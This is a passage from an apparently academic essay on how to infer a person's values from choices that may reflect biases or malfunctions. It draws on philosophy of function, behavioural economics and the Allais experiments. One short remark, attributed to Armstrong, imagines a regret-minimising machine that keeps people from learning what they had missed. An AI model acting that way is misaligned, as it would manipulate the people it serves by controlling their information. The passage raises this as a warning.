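They illustrate this with bets on a fair coin. After three heads in a row, a woman chooses a bet that pays $85 on heads and $120 on tails over one that pays $120 on heads and $90 on tails. The bet she chose is worth $102.50 on average, and the other $105. After three tails, she makes the same mistake in reverse. When she has seen no flips, she takes the better bet each time. If we assume that her preference for money doesn't depend on how a coin falls, her choices show that she thinks tails is "due" after a run of heads. This belief is the gambler's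 fallacy, and we can check it against the true probability.

Once we know about this mistake, we can use it to learn what else she wants. After three heads, she prefers four apples on heads and four oranges on tails to five oranges on heads and five apples on tails. Since she expects tails, she is giving up a piece of fruit to improve what she thinks are her chances of getting oranges. So she likes oranges more than apples. In the language of planners, the assumption fixes a small part of the reward function, which lets us infer part of the planner, her false belief about coins. That belief then lets us infer more of the reward function.

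*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* reports a similar use of this strategy in professional tennis. Researchers treated the server's goal as known, so they could identify what servers believe about how their serving strategy affects their chance of winning.

This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann, because someone could still claim that the woman simply enjoys betting on tails after heads, and none of her choices would refute it. Kőszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, call such preferences "wacky" and reject them because the gambler's fallacy is a simpler theory that also explains behaviour elsewhere. They acknowledge in a note that their assumptions may contain hidden value judgements, but reply that the standard assumptions may too.

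Kőszegi and Rabin's method is most convincing when there is an independent standard of correctness, as there is for coins. It is harder to apply when the mistake concerns the person's own future wants. They describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetics and would commit to that now, but who chooses anaesthetics when the time comes. Her prediction was wrong, but the reason is unclear. She may have failed to imagine how bad the pain would be, in which case her later choice is the one to respect, or her self-control may have failed, in which case the earlier choice is the one to respect. The behaviour described so far fits both explanations, so Kőszegi and Rabin suggest looking for further behaviour that would distinguish them.

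The afternoon snacks raise a similar question. Kőszegi and Rabin usually assume that people in a given state understand what they want in that state, so hungry people are good judges of what to eat when hungry. If the snack will arrive when the worker is hungry, this assumption favours the Mars bar she picked while hungry. But Kőszegi and Rabin add that with impulsive consumption, people may judge better when they are *not* in the state, which could favour the apple. We have to decide whether hunger helps her judge what she wants or tempts her away from it before we can infer from her choices which snack she wants.

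To apply the method to the mugs, we would need an assumption as hard to dispute as the one about money and coins. The natural candidate is that a mug's worth to a person doesn't depend on whether she already owns it. If we assume that, the gap between sellers and choosers is an error, but the two accounts of the experiment disagree about whether that assumption is true.

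## What makes a brain process a malfunction

If scientists could find the brain's faults by examining how it works instead of what the person chooses, they could set aside the behaviour those faults produce and infer the person's values from the rest. But they would need to know what the brain processes behind a choice are for, and this is much less obvious than it is for a machine part. A mechanic can find a slipping clutch without asking where the driver wants to go because the mechanic knows what a clutch is for.

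### Kripke on breakdowns

The philosopher Saul Kripke argued that the physical facts about a machine do not determine when it is malfunctioning. He sketched the argument in a footnote to his 1982 book on Wittgenstein and developed it in a 1984 lecture, which Burgess (2016) explains from a transcript in *Kripke on Functionalism*. Kripke was arguing against functionalism, the view that mental states are like the states of a program that the brain runs.

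No physical multiplying machine gives the right product for every pair of numbers, because its memory is finite, it sometimes makes errors, and it eventually breaks down. So its outputs also fit functions other than multiplication. One of these, which Burgess calls "nultiplication", gives the product when the inputs are smaller than N and zero otherwise, where N is a power of ten greater than the number of elementary particles in the visible universe. Nobody will ever enter a number that large, so the machine's record can't show which of the two functions it computes.

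Kripke argues that "going wrong" is not a physical property, in answer to the natural reply that the machine would give the true product if nothing went wrong. Suppose the machine drops a carried digit whenever its circuits overheat. This disposition is as much a part of its physics as its disposition to carry correctly when cool. The machine malfunctions only when considered as an implementation of some program, just as 0.9999999 was an error only if the pocket calculator was computing division. If the program is "multiply when cool and drop the carry when hot", the machine is working correctly, and it would be malfunctioning if it gave the true product while hot.

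The calculator's designers could tell us which program they intended. We tend to overlook how much we rely on designers' intentions because the machines we talk about did not, as Kripke put it, just fall from the sky. No human engineer designed the brain, and Burgess adds that if a god did, that god would also have to have told us the plan. Without such a revelation, the brain is "a piece of meat" that we can regard as running various programs.

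Kripke's argument goes further than Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem about planners and rewards, which concerns a learner that sees only what a person does. In Kripke's argument, even an observer who can inspect every part of a machine must be told what it is supposed to do before she can identify a fault in it.

Kripke argued similarly against the idea that what someone means by "+" consists in how she is disposed to answer sums. Guardo's *Rule-Following, Ideal Conditions and Finkish Dispositions* (2012) distinguishes two kinds of objection. The first is that a person's dispositions cover only a finite part of addition, and that some people are disposed to make mistakes. The second is that meaning is normative, since it bears on what she ought to answer and not just on what she will answer. Intentions are similar. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following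 and Intentionality*, someone intends to see Sartre's *No Exit* on Wednesday. If he stays home to grade logic exams, he hasn't done what he intended, however strongly he was disposed to stay home. If values work the same way, a habit can determine what a person does every time and still conflict with what the person cares about.

Some followers of David Lewis reply that nature has its own divisions, and that multiplication fits them while nultiplication doesn't. On their view, our imperfect practice picks out multiplication because it is the natural function nearby. Burgess responds only with disbelief. Even if this reply works for arithmetic, it would help little with the mugs, because "count losses the same as gains" and "count losses about twice as much" both seem natural enough for a brain to compute.

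### Miscomputation

Philosophers of computing call what goes wrong in the overheated machine *miscomputation*, but they disagree about what the term covers. In *Miscomputation*, Fresco and Primiero (2013) classified the ways a computing system can go wrong at each level of its design and implementation, and concluded that "malfunction", as philosophers of artefacts normally use the word, is only one of them. In *On malfunctioning software*, Floridi, Fresco and Primiero (2015) say that an artefact *dysfunctions* when it does not or cannot do what it is supposed to, and *misfunctions* when it may do its job but at least occasionally has unintended and undesirable effects. They argue that software as a type, rather than as a copy on a particular machine, can misfunction in a limited sense but cannot dysfunction.

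The distinction would be useful for people. A fear of heights that keeps a climber alive and also spoils her holidays looks like a misfunction. But calling an effect "unintended" and "undesirable" assumes we know whose intentions and desires count and what they are, and the climber's intentions and desires are what we are trying to identify.

Dewhurst (2020), in *There Is No Such Thing As Miscomputation*, argues that there are hardware problems and programming errors but no further, distinctively computational kind of malfunction. The idea of a hardware problem applies to brains more or less unchanged, and a stroke is one example. It is hard to say what would count as a programming error in a brain, since nobody programmed it.

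*The Challenge of Miscomputation* (Fresco and Shagrir, 2026) presents a dilemma for anyone who explains computation in terms of norms. If the norm for a system is to compute one specific function, then a system that deviates from that function isn't complying with the norm, so it isn't computing at all. If the norm is just to compute some function or other, then the system complies whatever function it computes, so it never *mis*computes.

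We can replace the computer with the mug seller. If the norm for her brain is to compute the mug's true worth of $3, then a brain that computes $7 has failed to value the mug at all, rather than misvalued it. That is hard to believe of someone who has just worked her way down a list of prices. If the norm is only to compute some valuation, $7 satisfies it as well as $3 does. One could instead let physics decide whether a system computes, and use a norm only to decide whether it computes the right thing. That may well rescue the idea of miscomputation, but we would still have to find the norm.

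### Functions without a designer

Biologists say that hearts and kidneys have functions without supposing that anyone designed them, and philosophers have offered several accounts of what justifies this. Two hypothetical people can help test whether any of these accounts can separate values from faults. Nora craves sugar, eats a packet of biscuits most evenings and has wanted for years to be rid of the craving. Martin belongs to a religious order, has never felt drawn to sweet things and treasures the plain life that this makes easy for him. A standard that matched people's values would classify Nora's craving as a fault, but not Martin's indifference to sweet things.

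According to the *selected-effects* account, which Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander developed in the 1980s and early 1990s, the function of a trait is the effect for which natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping helped our ancestors survive, so only the pumping is a function. A heart that can't pump is malfunctioning, even though the laws of physics apply to it just as they do to a healthy heart.

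This account classifies Nora and Martin the wrong way round. When sugar was scarce, a craving for it presumably led our ancestors to ripe fruit and honey, and those with the craving left more descendants. Nora's craving drives her towards calories as theirs did, so on this account it is working properly. Martin's indifference looks like the failure of a mechanism that selection favoured, so it counts as a malfunction.

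Burgess would object at an earlier point. He notes that the Oxford English Dictionary defines "function" as an activity *or* a purpose, and he thinks natural selection supplies only the activity. On his view, Darwinians can say that moving blood is what the heart does, but not what it is for. Millikan and Neander would answer that hearts exist because earlier hearts moved blood, not because they made noise, and that this history is enough to count some hearts as malfunctioning. I find their answer persuasive for hearts. But the standard it gives concerns descendants, and Nora's complaint has nothing to do with how many she will have.

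Many mental traits also can't be judged by selected function, because a trait that has none can't fail to perform it. Lilienfeld and Marino argue that many mental functions are neutral by-products of adaptations rather than adaptations themselves. Reading is a plausible example, since writing is too recent for selection to have shaped the brain for it.

Robert Cummins proposed in 1975 that a part's function is what it contributes to a capacity of the system that contains it. The heart's function is to pump because pumping helps explain how the body circulates nutrients. This account doesn't depend on the part's history, but we have to choose the capacity. Nora's craving contributes to her capacities to store energy and to get tooth decay, and it interferes with her capacity to carry out her plans. If we choose her capacity to live by her values, the craving counts as a fault, as she would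 wish, but we must already know her values. This is the same problem as Kripke's missing program, and Cummins's account lets us fill in the program to suit our interests.

In the 1970s, Christopher Boorse developed a theory that defines disease statistically. He divided each species into reference classes by age and sex. In a healthy organism, each part contributes to survival and reproduction at least as efficiently as is typical for the class, and a part that falls below that level is diseased. By this standard, an ordinary craving for sugar is healthy because most people like sugar, while Martin's missing appetite might count as a deficiency. The mug sellers also count as healthy, because nearly everyone in their position asks for more.

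On this approach, whether a trait counts as a disease can depend on other people. If everyone else's appetite for sugar changed enough, Nora's might become a disease without any change in Nora. But Boorse meant his theory to describe what pathologists count as disease, and he denied that having a disease is always bad for someone. He would not have expected the theory to identify anyone's values.

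### Harmful dysfunction

Jerome Wakefield defined a mental disorder as a "harmful dysfunction", as summarised in *Mental Disorder as a Roschian Concept* (Lilienfeld and Marino, 1995). In his view, a dysfunction occurs when a system fails to perform the function it was naturally selected for, and calling it harmful is a value judgement.

Under the second condition, Martin has no disorder, because his appetite may be dysfunctional but does him no harm. Nora's craving harms her, but it does what selection favoured, so it doesn't count as a disorder either. Wakefield might reasonably reply that she has a problem and not a disorder, which is what most doctors would say. But hers is the sort of problem we wanted to detect.

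In *The Developmental Plasticity Challenge to Wakefield's View*, Garson raises an objection that makes such cases look less exceptional. Some mechanisms adjust a growing child to the conditions around it. One of them might, for example, respond to hunger in infancy by setting the appetite high for life. If food later becomes plentiful, the adult could suffer badly from that appetite even though every mechanism involved worked as it should. Philosophers have been notably sceptical of Wakefield's analysis, and *Defining Mental Disorder* (2021), which includes Garson's chapter, collects their criticisms and his replies.

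The harm condition also protects people like Martin less securely than it seems to, because Wakefield defines harm by *social* values. Ballesteros and Batalla discuss Jean Améry, a philosopher who survived the Holocaust and refused a diagnosis of "KZ-Syndrom", a label for the lasting psychological effects of the concentration camps. Améry defended his resentment as a moral response to what people had done. If a clinician showed that some mechanism for letting go of old injuries had stopped working in him, and his society regarded lifelong resentment as harmful, he would meet both of Wakefield's conditions, and one of his firmest commitments would be a symptom.

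### Corrupted hardware

A different argument treats a working adaptation as the fault. *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)*, an online essay (Yudkowsky, 2008), describes a revolutionary who sincerely believes that he would rule better than the corrupt people in charge. He takes power for the good of the tribe, and power corrupts him as it did them, though he never planned this. He inherited both the sincere belief and the tendency to be corrupted because his ancestors went through the same sequence and left more descendants as a result. More generally, Yudkowsky thinks people sometimes evolve to believe they are doing something for others, while other adaptations turn the action to their own benefit.

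Yudkowsky asks what people should do if they suspect that they are running on "corrupted hardware" of this kind. Seizing power would just seem right to them, without any feeling of corruption. He answers that they should treat this impression as poor evidence and follow a rule against cheating to gain power, even when cheating seems certain to help everyone.

Some invented numbers show why the evidence is poor. Suppose that seizing power would really benefit the tribe in 1 case out of 100. Suppose also that it seems beneficial to the would-be ruler in 95 percent of those cases and, because of the bias, in 50 percent of the others. Then when it seems beneficial to him, the probability that it is so is

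(0.01 × 0.95) / (0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.50) ≈ 0.02.

His conviction has raised the probability from 1 percent to about 2 percent, so he would do much better to obey the rule.

Yudkowsky does not think the rule is right for every mind. He imagines creatures with the opposite bias, who overestimate the harm they do to others whenever they benefit themselves. Without a rule to go ahead anyway, they would refuse to breathe for fear of using up someone else's oxygen. He also thinks a well-designed artificial intelligence would not need the human rule, because the tendency to be corrupted by power is a specific human adaptation.

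On the selected-effects account, the revolutionary's brain is working properly. Yudkowsky calls it corrupted because he judges it by what the revolutionary himself cares about, which is the good of the tribe. That seems to be the standard we have been looking for, but he assumes it rather than deriving it from anything about the brain. One early commenter told him to spell out what "corrupt" means, and asked whether the mechanism is specific to human evolution or would also affect competing AIs.

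The commenter had a point. Natural selection gave the revolutionary both a concern for his tribe and an appetite for power. Someone could say that he really values power and that his public spirit is the distortion, a form of self-promotion that he sincerely believes. We can't refute this by appealing to evolution, because it explains both motives by their usefulness to his genes. If that usefulness discredits his appetite for power, it also discredits his concern for his tribe.

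Part of Yudkowsky's argument survives the objection. The revolutionary believes that his rule will benefit the tribe, and we can check this against what happens to the tribe, much as we could check the gambler's belief about coins against the true odds. So the evolutionary explanation can give him good reason to distrust a belief without assuming anything about his values. But it doesn't give him a way to decide which of his motives to serve once he drops the belief. Readers who already identify with their concern for others, as Yudkowsky's readers presumably did, may never notice that the argument leaves this out.

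### Good use of a limited brain

Some researchers doubt the assumption we have made so far, that errors are signs of defective or misused mental machinery. Herbert Simon argued in the 1950s that sensible ways of deciding have to suit both the environment and the limits of the mind, and that it is often reasonable to take the first option that is good enough. Gerd Gigerenzer and others developed this into the theory of *ecological rationality*, which holds that people make good use of heuristics, simple rules of thumb that exploit the structure of their surroundings. A heuristic that ignores most of the information can outperform an elaborate procedure that uses the information less effectively.

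This explains Nora's case better than the biological theories did. "Eat sweet things when you find them" is a rule that takes little thought and works well in a forest but badly in a supermarket. The rule is no more defective than it was, but it no longer fits where she lives. Even then, saying it works badly assumes a goal, since it is still a very efficient way to take in calories.

*Resource rationality* makes the idea of a good heuristic precise. Lieder (2020) defines it as reasoning and deciding by strategies that make the best possible use of the mind's limited resources. In the version of Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, the best heuristic for a given situation is the one, out of all those that the brain can carry out, that maximises

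E[u(result)] − E[cost],

where E stands for the expected value, u(result) for how good the resulting judgement or decision is for the person, and the cost for the time and mental effort that she could have spent on something else.

Suppose a shopper always buys the bigger jar because bigger jars usually cost less per gram. This rule is right 90 percent of the time, and a mistake costs her 50 cents. She could instead work out the price per gram, which always gives the right answer but takes 20 seconds. Using the rule takes one second, and her time is worth a cent per second.

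| Procedure | Cost of thinking | Expected cost of mistakes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the bigger jar | 1 cent | 0.10 × 50 = 5 cents | 6 cents |
| Work out the price per gram | 20 cents | 0 | 20 cents |

She should use the rule. Today, though, the smaller jar is on offer. She takes the bigger one as usual and loses 50 cents. Her bias towards big jars is the best procedure available to her, and it has just given her the wrong answer. (If a mistake cost more than $1.90, she ought to do the sum, since a tenth of that is 19 cents, the extra cost of thinking.)

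So a behaviour can fail to express what a person wants even when her brain is working properly. The shopper wants to pay less, and buying the bigger jar today does not help her do that. An assistant that can compare prices without effort should hand her the smaller jar, but it would be wrong to conclude that her habit needs curing.

Many familiar biases may have this structure. Lieder and Griffiths report that many anchoring effects are consistent with an optimal trade-off between speed and accuracy in adjusting a first guess. They also list the gambler's fallacy among the biases that researchers have explained by the difference between laboratory tasks and the environments that people's strategies are adapted to.

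Another case is *probability matching*. Suppose one of two levers pays out on each round, and the left one pays 70 percent of the time. Someone who always pulls the left lever wins 70 percent of the rounds. Most people pull each lever about as often as it pays, which wins only 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58 percent. Edward Vul and colleagues showed that matching can be a good policy when thinking takes time. People who imagine a single round and bet on the outcome will match, and one imagined round is enough when acting takes no more than three times as long as imagining. Under the model, higher stakes justify imagining more rounds, and people do shift towards always pulling the better lever when the stakes rise. This fits the theory, but the same shift would occur if people matched out of a mild taste for variety and gave it up when more money was at stake.

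People do not always make the best use of their limited time and mental resources. In some perceptual tasks they gather more evidence than is worth their time, which contradicts the common view that people think too little. In studies of planning, they achieved about 86 percent of the best possible trade-off between the quality of a decision and the time it took, and agreed with the optimal strategy about 55 percent of the time. Lieder and Griffiths present resource rationality as a method for building models of the mind, and explicitly not as a new standard for judging it. This is a reason for caution about calling the shortfall a malfunction, even though it remains after allowing for limited resources.

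Their caution seems right, because the method begins with the modeller's description of the problem a mental process is supposed to solve, including u. If she gets u wrong, she can still make the model fit by revising her assumptions about costs, and then she can mistake a value for a way of saving effort, or the reverse. There is also some tension over whose u it is. In the formula it belongs to the person, but Lieder and Griffiths think that most of our heuristics came from evolution as well as learning and development. Learning may fit heuristics to what a person cares about reasonably well, but evolution selected for reproduction, and a heuristic that was ideal for that may be a poor one for Nora's purposes.

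Resource rationality adds a third account of the mug sellers. Perhaps people who are unsure what a thing is worth to them follow a rule of never selling it for anything near their first guess. In ordinary life this rule would protect them, with little effort, from buyers who know more than they do. It would also help explain why people traded so readily in Kahneman and colleagues' markets for tokens, where everyone knew exactly what a token was worth to them. If this is what happened, the extra $4 came from a process that was working properly, but it was still a mistake about the mug, unless losing the mug mattered to the sellers in its own right. If it did, the loss belongs in u, and they may have asked the right price.

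## Tests that rely on the person's own judgement

Nora wants to be rid of her craving for sugar, and Martin is glad that he has none. Natural selection was a poor guide to which of them has a fault, but a much simpler rule gets both cases right: a behaviour is a fault if the person disowns it. This rule doesn't depend on a designer or a theory of what brains are for, but it does require an account of what disowning is and some reason to trust the part of the person that does it.

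### Desires about desires

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known account in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). A first-order desire is a desire to do or have something, such as to eat a biscuit. A higher-order desire is a desire about one's own desires. Frankfurt cared most about cases where a person wants a particular desire to be the one that moves her to act.

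Frankfurt compared three drug addicts. The unwilling addict craves the drug, also wants to abstain, and wants the second desire to win. Frankfurt thought that when this addict takes the drug anyway, he can meaningfully say that the force moving him is not his own. The willing addict would try to revive his craving if it faded. The "wanton" addict has no view about which of his desires should win. All three might take the drug equally often, so the test draws distinctions that a record of their drug-taking would not show. On this test, the craving is a fault in the unwilling addict but not in the willing one.

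The test gives no answer for a wanton, and ordinary people are wantons about many things. Presumably few of the students who asked $7 for a mug had an opinion on whether they wanted their reluctance to part with it to determine their price.

Gary Watson, in *Free Agency* (1975), objected that a higher-order desire is still only a desire. If Nora craves biscuits and also wants not to be moved by the craving, her two desires conflict, and calling one "higher" doesn't explain why it should count as more her own than the other. We could also ask whether she wants to have the higher desire, then whether she wants to want that, and so on. Frankfurt had said that a person can end this series by identifying decisively with one of her desires. But if she can simply decide to stop at the second level, it is hard to see why she couldn't have stopped at the first.

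Watson distinguished *valuing* from *desiring*. A mother whose baby is screaming in the bath may feel a sudden urge to drown it. She sees no merit in drowning the baby, not even merit that other considerations outweigh. A squash player who has just suffered a humiliating defeat may want to hit his opponent in the face with the racket, and he too sees nothing good in doing so. On Watson's view, a person's values show in her judgements about what is worth doing, while her desires show in what actually moves her. When the two conflict, her judgements represent her own standpoint.

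This comes close to the idea of a hardware artefact, but a fault in the brain can produce judgements of worth as well as urges. A woman with anorexia may sincerely judge that being thin matters more than almost anything else, and regard her hunger as a weakness. Under both Frankfurt's test and Watson's, her self-starvation then counts as her own and her hunger does not.

The same difficulty arises without any illness in Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn. Huck helps Jim escape from slavery, although he was raised to believe that this is theft. He resolves to turn Jim in, finds that he can't do it, and condemns himself as weak. Jonathan Bennett discussed the case in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (1974). Most readers feel that Huck's sympathy expresses what he cares about better than the principles he professes do. If they are right, Huck disowns one of his own values when he condemns himself.

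We could count a person's disowning of a desire only if no fault produced it, but then we need another test to detect those faults. One candidate is what the person would want if she were fully informed and reasoning well, which has a large literature. Nora's statement that she hates her craving is also still behaviour, so we need a normative assumption to infer her values from it.

### Felt regret

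In the online essay *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong tried out one such assumption, that people reveal what they really wanted when they feel and express regret. He meant the emotion, not the loss that technical papers also call regret.

In Armstrong's example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone, each with a 50 percent chance. Afterwards she says whether she is happy or unhappy with the gift. We observe that she says she is happy when she gets the sword and unhappy when she gets the phone. Armstrong considers just two planners, one fully rational and one fully anti-rational, like the contrarian who wanted fruit and took cake.

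Let α be how much more the sword is worth to her than the phone. Let a be how much more it is worth to her to say "happy" than "unhappy" after getting the sword, and let b be the same quantity after getting the phone. (Armstrong splits a and b into smaller parts, which makes no difference here.) If she is rational, what she says implies that

a ≥ 0 ≥ b,

and if she is anti-rational, it implies that

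a ≤ 0 ≤ b.

Neither condition mentions α, because chance and not the woman decides which gift she gets. That leaves four accounts of her:

| What she prefers | What she wants to do when she speaks | Planner | If her regret is accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sword | Tell the truth | Rational | Survives |
| Phone | Lie | Rational | Excluded |
| Sword | Lie | Anti-rational | Survives |
| Phone | Tell the truth | Anti-rational | Excluded |

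If we assume her regret is accurate, then α ≥ 0, which rules out the two accounts on which she prefers the phone. We now know to give her the sword, but we still don't know whether she is rational, since she may be a bad liar who wanted the sword, tried to hide this and failed.

To address the possibility that she is a hopeless liar, Armstrong lets her influence which gift she gets. Suppose she reaches for the sword and then says she is happy with it. If she does prefer the sword, reaching for it was rational. Explaining her statement as a bungled lie would then require a planner that is rational about getting things but anti-rational about talking, which takes longer to describe. If she behaves the same way in many variants of the experiment, a preference for simple explanations will favour the view that she is rational throughout.

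The assumption about regret helps because simplicity alone could hardly distinguish a sensible account of a person from the reversed one. Here the reversed account requires that she prefer the phone, which the assumption rules out. We can then use simplicity to choose among the remaining accounts.

But the assumption that expressed regret is accurate is often false. Armstrong points out that she might be speaking in private or to a beloved but formal relative who has just handed her the present, and that she might be talking about some other gift. So we have to specify the contexts in which expressed regret is accurate. A long list of exceptions makes the sensible account complicated again, and we are back to sorting complicated biases from real values. A commenter added that if a person regrets every choice she makes, we can't learn her preferences from her regret. Armstrong also warned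 that unless we balance regret against other assumptions, we would merely build a machine that minimises regret, which it might do by never letting people find out what they had missed.

One possible test is to ask people which of their regrets are genuine. In a sequel, also called *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong considers training a learner on a database of statements that people have labelled as honest or misleading. The labels are human statements too, so they can be unreliable in the same way. Someone who says "I am not racist" may be mistaken, and we gain little if he adds that he was telling the truth. If other people label his statement, the correction depends on their biases.

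The sequel also separates regret about an outcome from regret about an action. "I wish I'd got the sword" suggests what a person wants. "I knew it was the wrong decision when I made it" also suggests that she chose badly by her own standards, so it is evidence about the planner as well. People often confuse the two kinds of regret. Someone who bets on a fair coin at excellent odds and loses may blame herself for betting, although she would be right to take the same bet tomorrow.

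Armstrong then asks why nearly everyone agrees that anchoring is a bias, and imagines three experiments in which people offer more for a product in one condition than in another. In the first, the conditions differ only in whether the buyer has just heard a high or a low random number. In the second, the seller has either complimented or insulted the buyer. In the third, the buyer also knows that the exchange will be broadcast to the world. Armstrong would call the change in price a bias in the first case, perfectly rational in the third, and something in between in the second. The change in behaviour is the same each time, and our verdict depends on whether we think its cause matters. He concludes that a theory of rationality is mainly a theory of what shouldn't matter to people.

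### Savage's change of mind

The most famous case of someone disowning his own choice involves the Allais paradox, in which many people choose between two pairs of gambles in a way that contradicts expected utility theory. Maurice Allais put two such choices to Leonard Savage over lunch at a Paris symposium in May 1952, as Dietrich, Staras and Sugden recount in *Savage’s response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (2020). Savage had just presented what became the standard statement of the theory, and his answers violated one of its axioms.

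Savage later described how he had changed his mind. He imagined a lottery with a hundred numbered tickets and wrote the four gambles out like this:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $500,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Gamble 2 | Nothing | $2.5 million | $500,000 |
| Gamble 3 | $500,000 | $500,000 | Nothing |
| Gamble 4 | Nothing | $2.5 million | Nothing |

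Savage first chose Gamble 1 over Gamble 2, and Gamble 4 over Gamble 3. If the winning ticket is between 12 and 100, both gambles in a pair pay the same, so he could ignore those tickets under a rule called the *sure-thing principle*. With only eleven tickets left, both choices were between $500,000 and ten chances in eleven of $2.5 million. He found that he preferred the $500,000, so he switched from Gamble 4 to Gamble 3. He said that he had "corrected an error", though he still felt drawn to his first answer.

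The theory couldn't determine which of the two answers to change, so Savage decided that by reflection. Someone more willing to take risks could have followed the same reasoning and switched from Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 instead.

Allais thought nothing needed correcting. Mongin (2019), in *The Allais paradox*, emphasises that Allais offered his examples as an argument about how a rational man chooses, not as an observation about how real people choose. Only the first situation offers a fortune for certain, and a person may reasonably care about certainty for its own sake.

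The table may also lead someone to change her answer even though she hasn't found a mistake. Suppose Gamble 2 worries her because she could end up with nothing when she could have been rich. If she knows only the probabilities in the second situation, she can take Gamble 4, lose, and tell herself that she would probably have lost anyway. The table takes away this comfort by showing that with ticket 1 she would have won $500,000 by choosing Gamble 3. She might then change her answer because the table has altered the choice in a way that matters to her.

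Dietrich and colleagues accept that Savage's reasoning was coherent but deny that it entitles economists to identify errors in other people's choices. An economist can see that someone's preferences are inconsistent, but to correct them she would have to find the faulty mental process that produced one of them. Savage settled this in his own case by consulting his taste, which nobody else could have done for him.

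### Gilboa's criterion

The economist Itzhak Gilboa defines rationality by the person's own verdict. In the 2010 version that Dietrich and colleagues quote, a way of behaving is rational for someone if she doesn't wish to change it when confronted with an analysis of it. Gilboa has also said that a choice is irrational for her if she is embarrassed by it once someone has explained it to her. By this standard, Savage's first answers were irrational for Savage, but the same answers may have been rational for Allais.

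The criterion respects differences between people, and we can test it in a laboratory. But people who can't follow the explanation feel no embarrassment, so their choices count as rational for them, though the same choices might have counted as irrational with a better teacher. The result also depends on which analysis a person hears. For the Allais choices, that could be Savage's table or Allais's remarks about certainty.

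### Showing people their own inconsistencies

In 1974 Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky ran a test of this kind with the Allais paradox. Participants made the choices, read an argument for the position they had not taken, and chose again. Violations of the sure-thing principle persisted. There were only 29 participants and the gambles were hypothetical, so for decades the result was suggestive at best.

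Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, ran a larger experiment with real money. For each of six standard rules of rational choice, their 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University, first decided whether to have a choice made according to the rule or to choose for themselves. They knew that the gambles could pay anything from $0 to $30, but not which gambles the rule would apply to. They then made 33 choices between gambles, which the experimenters had selected to tempt them into breaking the rules. Finally, they saw each conflict between a rule they had adopted and their choices, and could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or do neither.

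Participants might adopt any rule an experimenter shows them. To check for this, Nielsen and Rehbeck mixed in a reversed version of each rule, such as "if you prefer A to B and B to C, you get C rather than A". About 85 percent of participants adopted a given sensible rule, and about 10 percent a given reversed one. But adopting a rule did not help people follow it. Those who had adopted a sensible rule broke it 30 percent of the time, and those who hadn't broke it 24 percent of the time, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

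Their responses to the conflicts varied a good deal from rule to rule. One rule, *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, requires that someone who picks A from A, B and C also pick A from A and B. Another, *independence*, requires that someone who prefers one gamble to another still prefer it after both are mixed in the same proportion with a third. The usual Allais answers violate the second rule.

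| Rule adopted and broken | Conflicts | Changed the choices to fit | Dropped the rule | Left the conflict alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six sensible rules | 468 | 47% | 13% | 37% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 63 | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 96 | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| All six reversed rules | 124 | 20% | 35% | 33% |

(The remaining responses were mixtures, or changes that still broke the rule.)

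Nielsen and Rehbeck count the 47 percent as mistakes by the participants' own standards, because people who could see both the rule and their choices favored the rule. They do not claim that violations are mistakes in general. The conflicts that people left unresolved are harder to interpret, because participants had just endorsed a rule and seen that they were breaking it, yet changed neither their endorsement nor their choices. Fatigue may explain some of this. In a version where declining a rule cost a dollar and people had more conflicts to resolve, they left 33 percent of the first conflicts unresolved and 65 percent of the last.

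The evidence about independence, the Allais rule, was weaker when Nielsen and Rehbeck ran their experiment online. Among 500 participants, 75 percent adopted independence and 25 percent adopted its reverse. When their choices conflicted with the rule they had adopted, they changed the choices to fit it 31 percent of the time, whether the rule was independence or its reverse. Participants who scored below average on a test of careful thinking were about twice as likely to change their choices to fit independence as to drop it, while those who scored above average were about equally likely to do either. If people came to accept independence by thinking hard, we would expect the above-average scorers to favour it more.

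Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalysed the original data rule by rule. They confirmed that people adopt sensible rules more readily than reversed ones. They also examined whether people are more willing to revise their choices to follow a sensible rule than a reversed one, and found clear evidence of this for only two of the six rules, irrelevant alternatives and transitivity (if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C). In a new online experiment with 451 people, which tested only irrelevant alternatives, participants who had broken the rule corrected 21 percent of their violations on average, compared with 7 percent for the reversed rule.

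For the other four rules, the lack of an effect is weak evidence that people reject them. Laboratory participants revised 79 percent of their violations of the simplest rule, which requires making the same choice twice, but the comparison with its reverse was based on only seven cases. Bayle and colleagues also offer two explanations, which have very different implications for someone trying to help. People may reject independence when they understand it, as two recent replications of Slovic and Tversky's result suggest. Or the rule may be so complicated that people can't see they have broken it, even with the rule and their choices in front of them.

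*Reconsidering Risk Aversion* (Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball, 2020) provides some evidence for the second explanation. To make the rules easy, the researchers split independence into six simpler principles and used only probabilities of 25 and 50 percent. They asked 596 Cornell University students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement. The students then saw pairs of choices that ought to match, said whether it made sense for the answers to be the same or different, and could revise them. About half of the pairs already matched, so the researchers could see how often people revise simply because they are asked.

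The 237 students who came back for a second session two to four weeks later revised 46 percent of their inconsistent choices but only 1.9 percent of those that already matched. By the end, they showed 8.4 percent of the possible inconsistencies, down from 22.4 percent, and 5.3 percent of the possible preference cycles, down from 38.1 percent. The low revision rate for matching choices shows that students were not changing answers at random. But on seeing two answers that differed, they may have guessed what the experimenters were hoping for, and because the choices were hypothetical, they lost nothing by going along.

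Repeated reconsideration did not reduce violations of one principle, which is roughly that possibilities which can no longer happen shouldn't affect a choice. Perhaps people really care about what might have been.

Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, built their experiment around that possibility. One of their choices looks like this:

| | 18% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
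|---|---|---|---|---|
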